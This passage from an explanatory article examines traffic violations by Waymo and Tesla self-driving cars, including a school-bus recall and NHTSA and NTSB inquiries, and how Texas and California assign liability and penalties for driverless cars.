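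The two companies' approaches still have a lot in common. Waymo's researchers used imitation in *ChauffeurNet* and in their later work with reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Most experienced urban driver* (2021) describes how the company's cars learn local habits from other drivers, such as where to wait before turning at a particular intersection. A Waymo that commits a violation could therefore be copying people too.

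For years Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness, but that changed in 2025. Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, said that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other drivers expect. According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), Waymo also says that driving more like humans has made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo needed "confidently assertive" driving to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

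Bindley describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched another Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign prohibiting it. Drossler had also heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely.

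Waymo would not discuss individual incidents, so the causes are uncertain. The jump at the four-way stop fits the company's decision to make its cars more assertive. The U-turn could equally have happened because the car missed a sign.

Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers did. This suggests that an automated car can be safer than people without obeying every rule. It does not show that assertive driving helped, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways. To test whether it helped, researchers would need to compare the same cars on similar roads before and after they began driving more assertively.

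### Passing stopped school buses

Waymo has explained the cause of its best-documented violation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car move.

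This was a system error caused by two functions that interacted badly. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, and Waymo's explanation does not involve imitating drivers who pass school buses. Waymo's cars received 12 related citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, with no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

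Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected cars on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools six.

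In one of the later incidents, on January 12, 2026, six vehicles passed a school bus in Austin while it was picking up students. Five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and the sixth was an empty Waymo. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), though a bystander might have thought it was following the others. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

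Waymo has had other failures that don't resemble human habits. A 2026 NHTSA recall notice concerns software that could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo's system has violations like these even though it has an independent safety check and a different design from Tesla's. A red-light or wrong-way violation by FSD is therefore not, on its own, evidence that imitation caused it.

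### Who gets the ticket

A person who breaks a traffic law usually pays for it. When software makes the decision, the penalty may go to someone who had no part in it:

| Car | Who answers for a traffic violation |
|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD (Supervised) | The human driver |
| Commercial driverless car in Texas | The company that holds the state authorization |
| Privately used driverless car in Texas | The car's owner |
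| Driverless car in California | The manufacturer, through a notice of noncompliance |

With FSD (Supervised), the driver is responsible even for a speed that Tesla's software chose, which is why Lambert, not Tesla, got the speeding ticket in Quebec. This gives drivers a reason to supervise, but Tesla has little financial reason to prevent minor violations unless enough customers complain or NHTSA intervenes.

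That division of responsibility did not fit Tesla's robotaxi service, because there was nobody in the driver's seat to blame. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with invited passengers in Model Ys. Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* notes that the rides were accompanied, so the cars had some supervision. Within days of the launch, NHTSA contacted Tesla about the videos of robotaxis speeding and swerving into an oncoming lane.

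According to FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, Texas law at the time made the owner of an automated driving system responsible for obeying traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the car. For the robotaxis, the owner would have been Tesla. But the law defined such a system as one that drives without human intervention or supervision, so Tesla could perhaps have argued that the cars fell outside the definition because its employee was present.

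The new Texas law removed that wording. It covers systems from Level 3 upward and treats the system as the operator whenever it is engaged. Any citation for a commercial driverless car goes to the company that holds the state authorization. Texas began enforcing the authorization requirement on May 28, 2026, and EVMagz (2026) reports that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in the state's records as an authorized operator that day. Police remain in charge of traffic enforcement, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), so they can now cite Tesla Robotaxi, LLC if one of its cars runs a red light in Austin.

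Taking the cars off the road is harder. Apart from paperwork failures, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can act only if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A habit of rolling through empty intersections would probably not meet that standard. The department must also give the company time to correct the problem before acting. The law requires only that a car be "capable of" obeying traffic law, and a car that speeds by design may well be capable of driving at the limit.

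California had the opposite problem, because its police could not cite a car without a driver. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could only talk to a company employee through the car's speaker. Since July 1, 2026, an officer there can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.

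SFMTA pointed out in comments on the draft rules that the notices replace the penalties and license points that human drivers face. The agency wanted police to be able to issue a notice as easily as they ticket a person. Small fines might not have changed companies' behavior much anyway. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and another 4,131 in 2026 by July 19, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Its service was growing, so the totals don't show whether each car parked worse. But the fines since January 2025 came to less than $1 million, or about $120 per ticket, a minor expense for a company owned by Alphabet.

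The California DMV's power to restrict a fleet matters more. It can limit how many cars drive, where, how fast and in what weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On November 17, 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had been using freeways in five of its 13 service areas.
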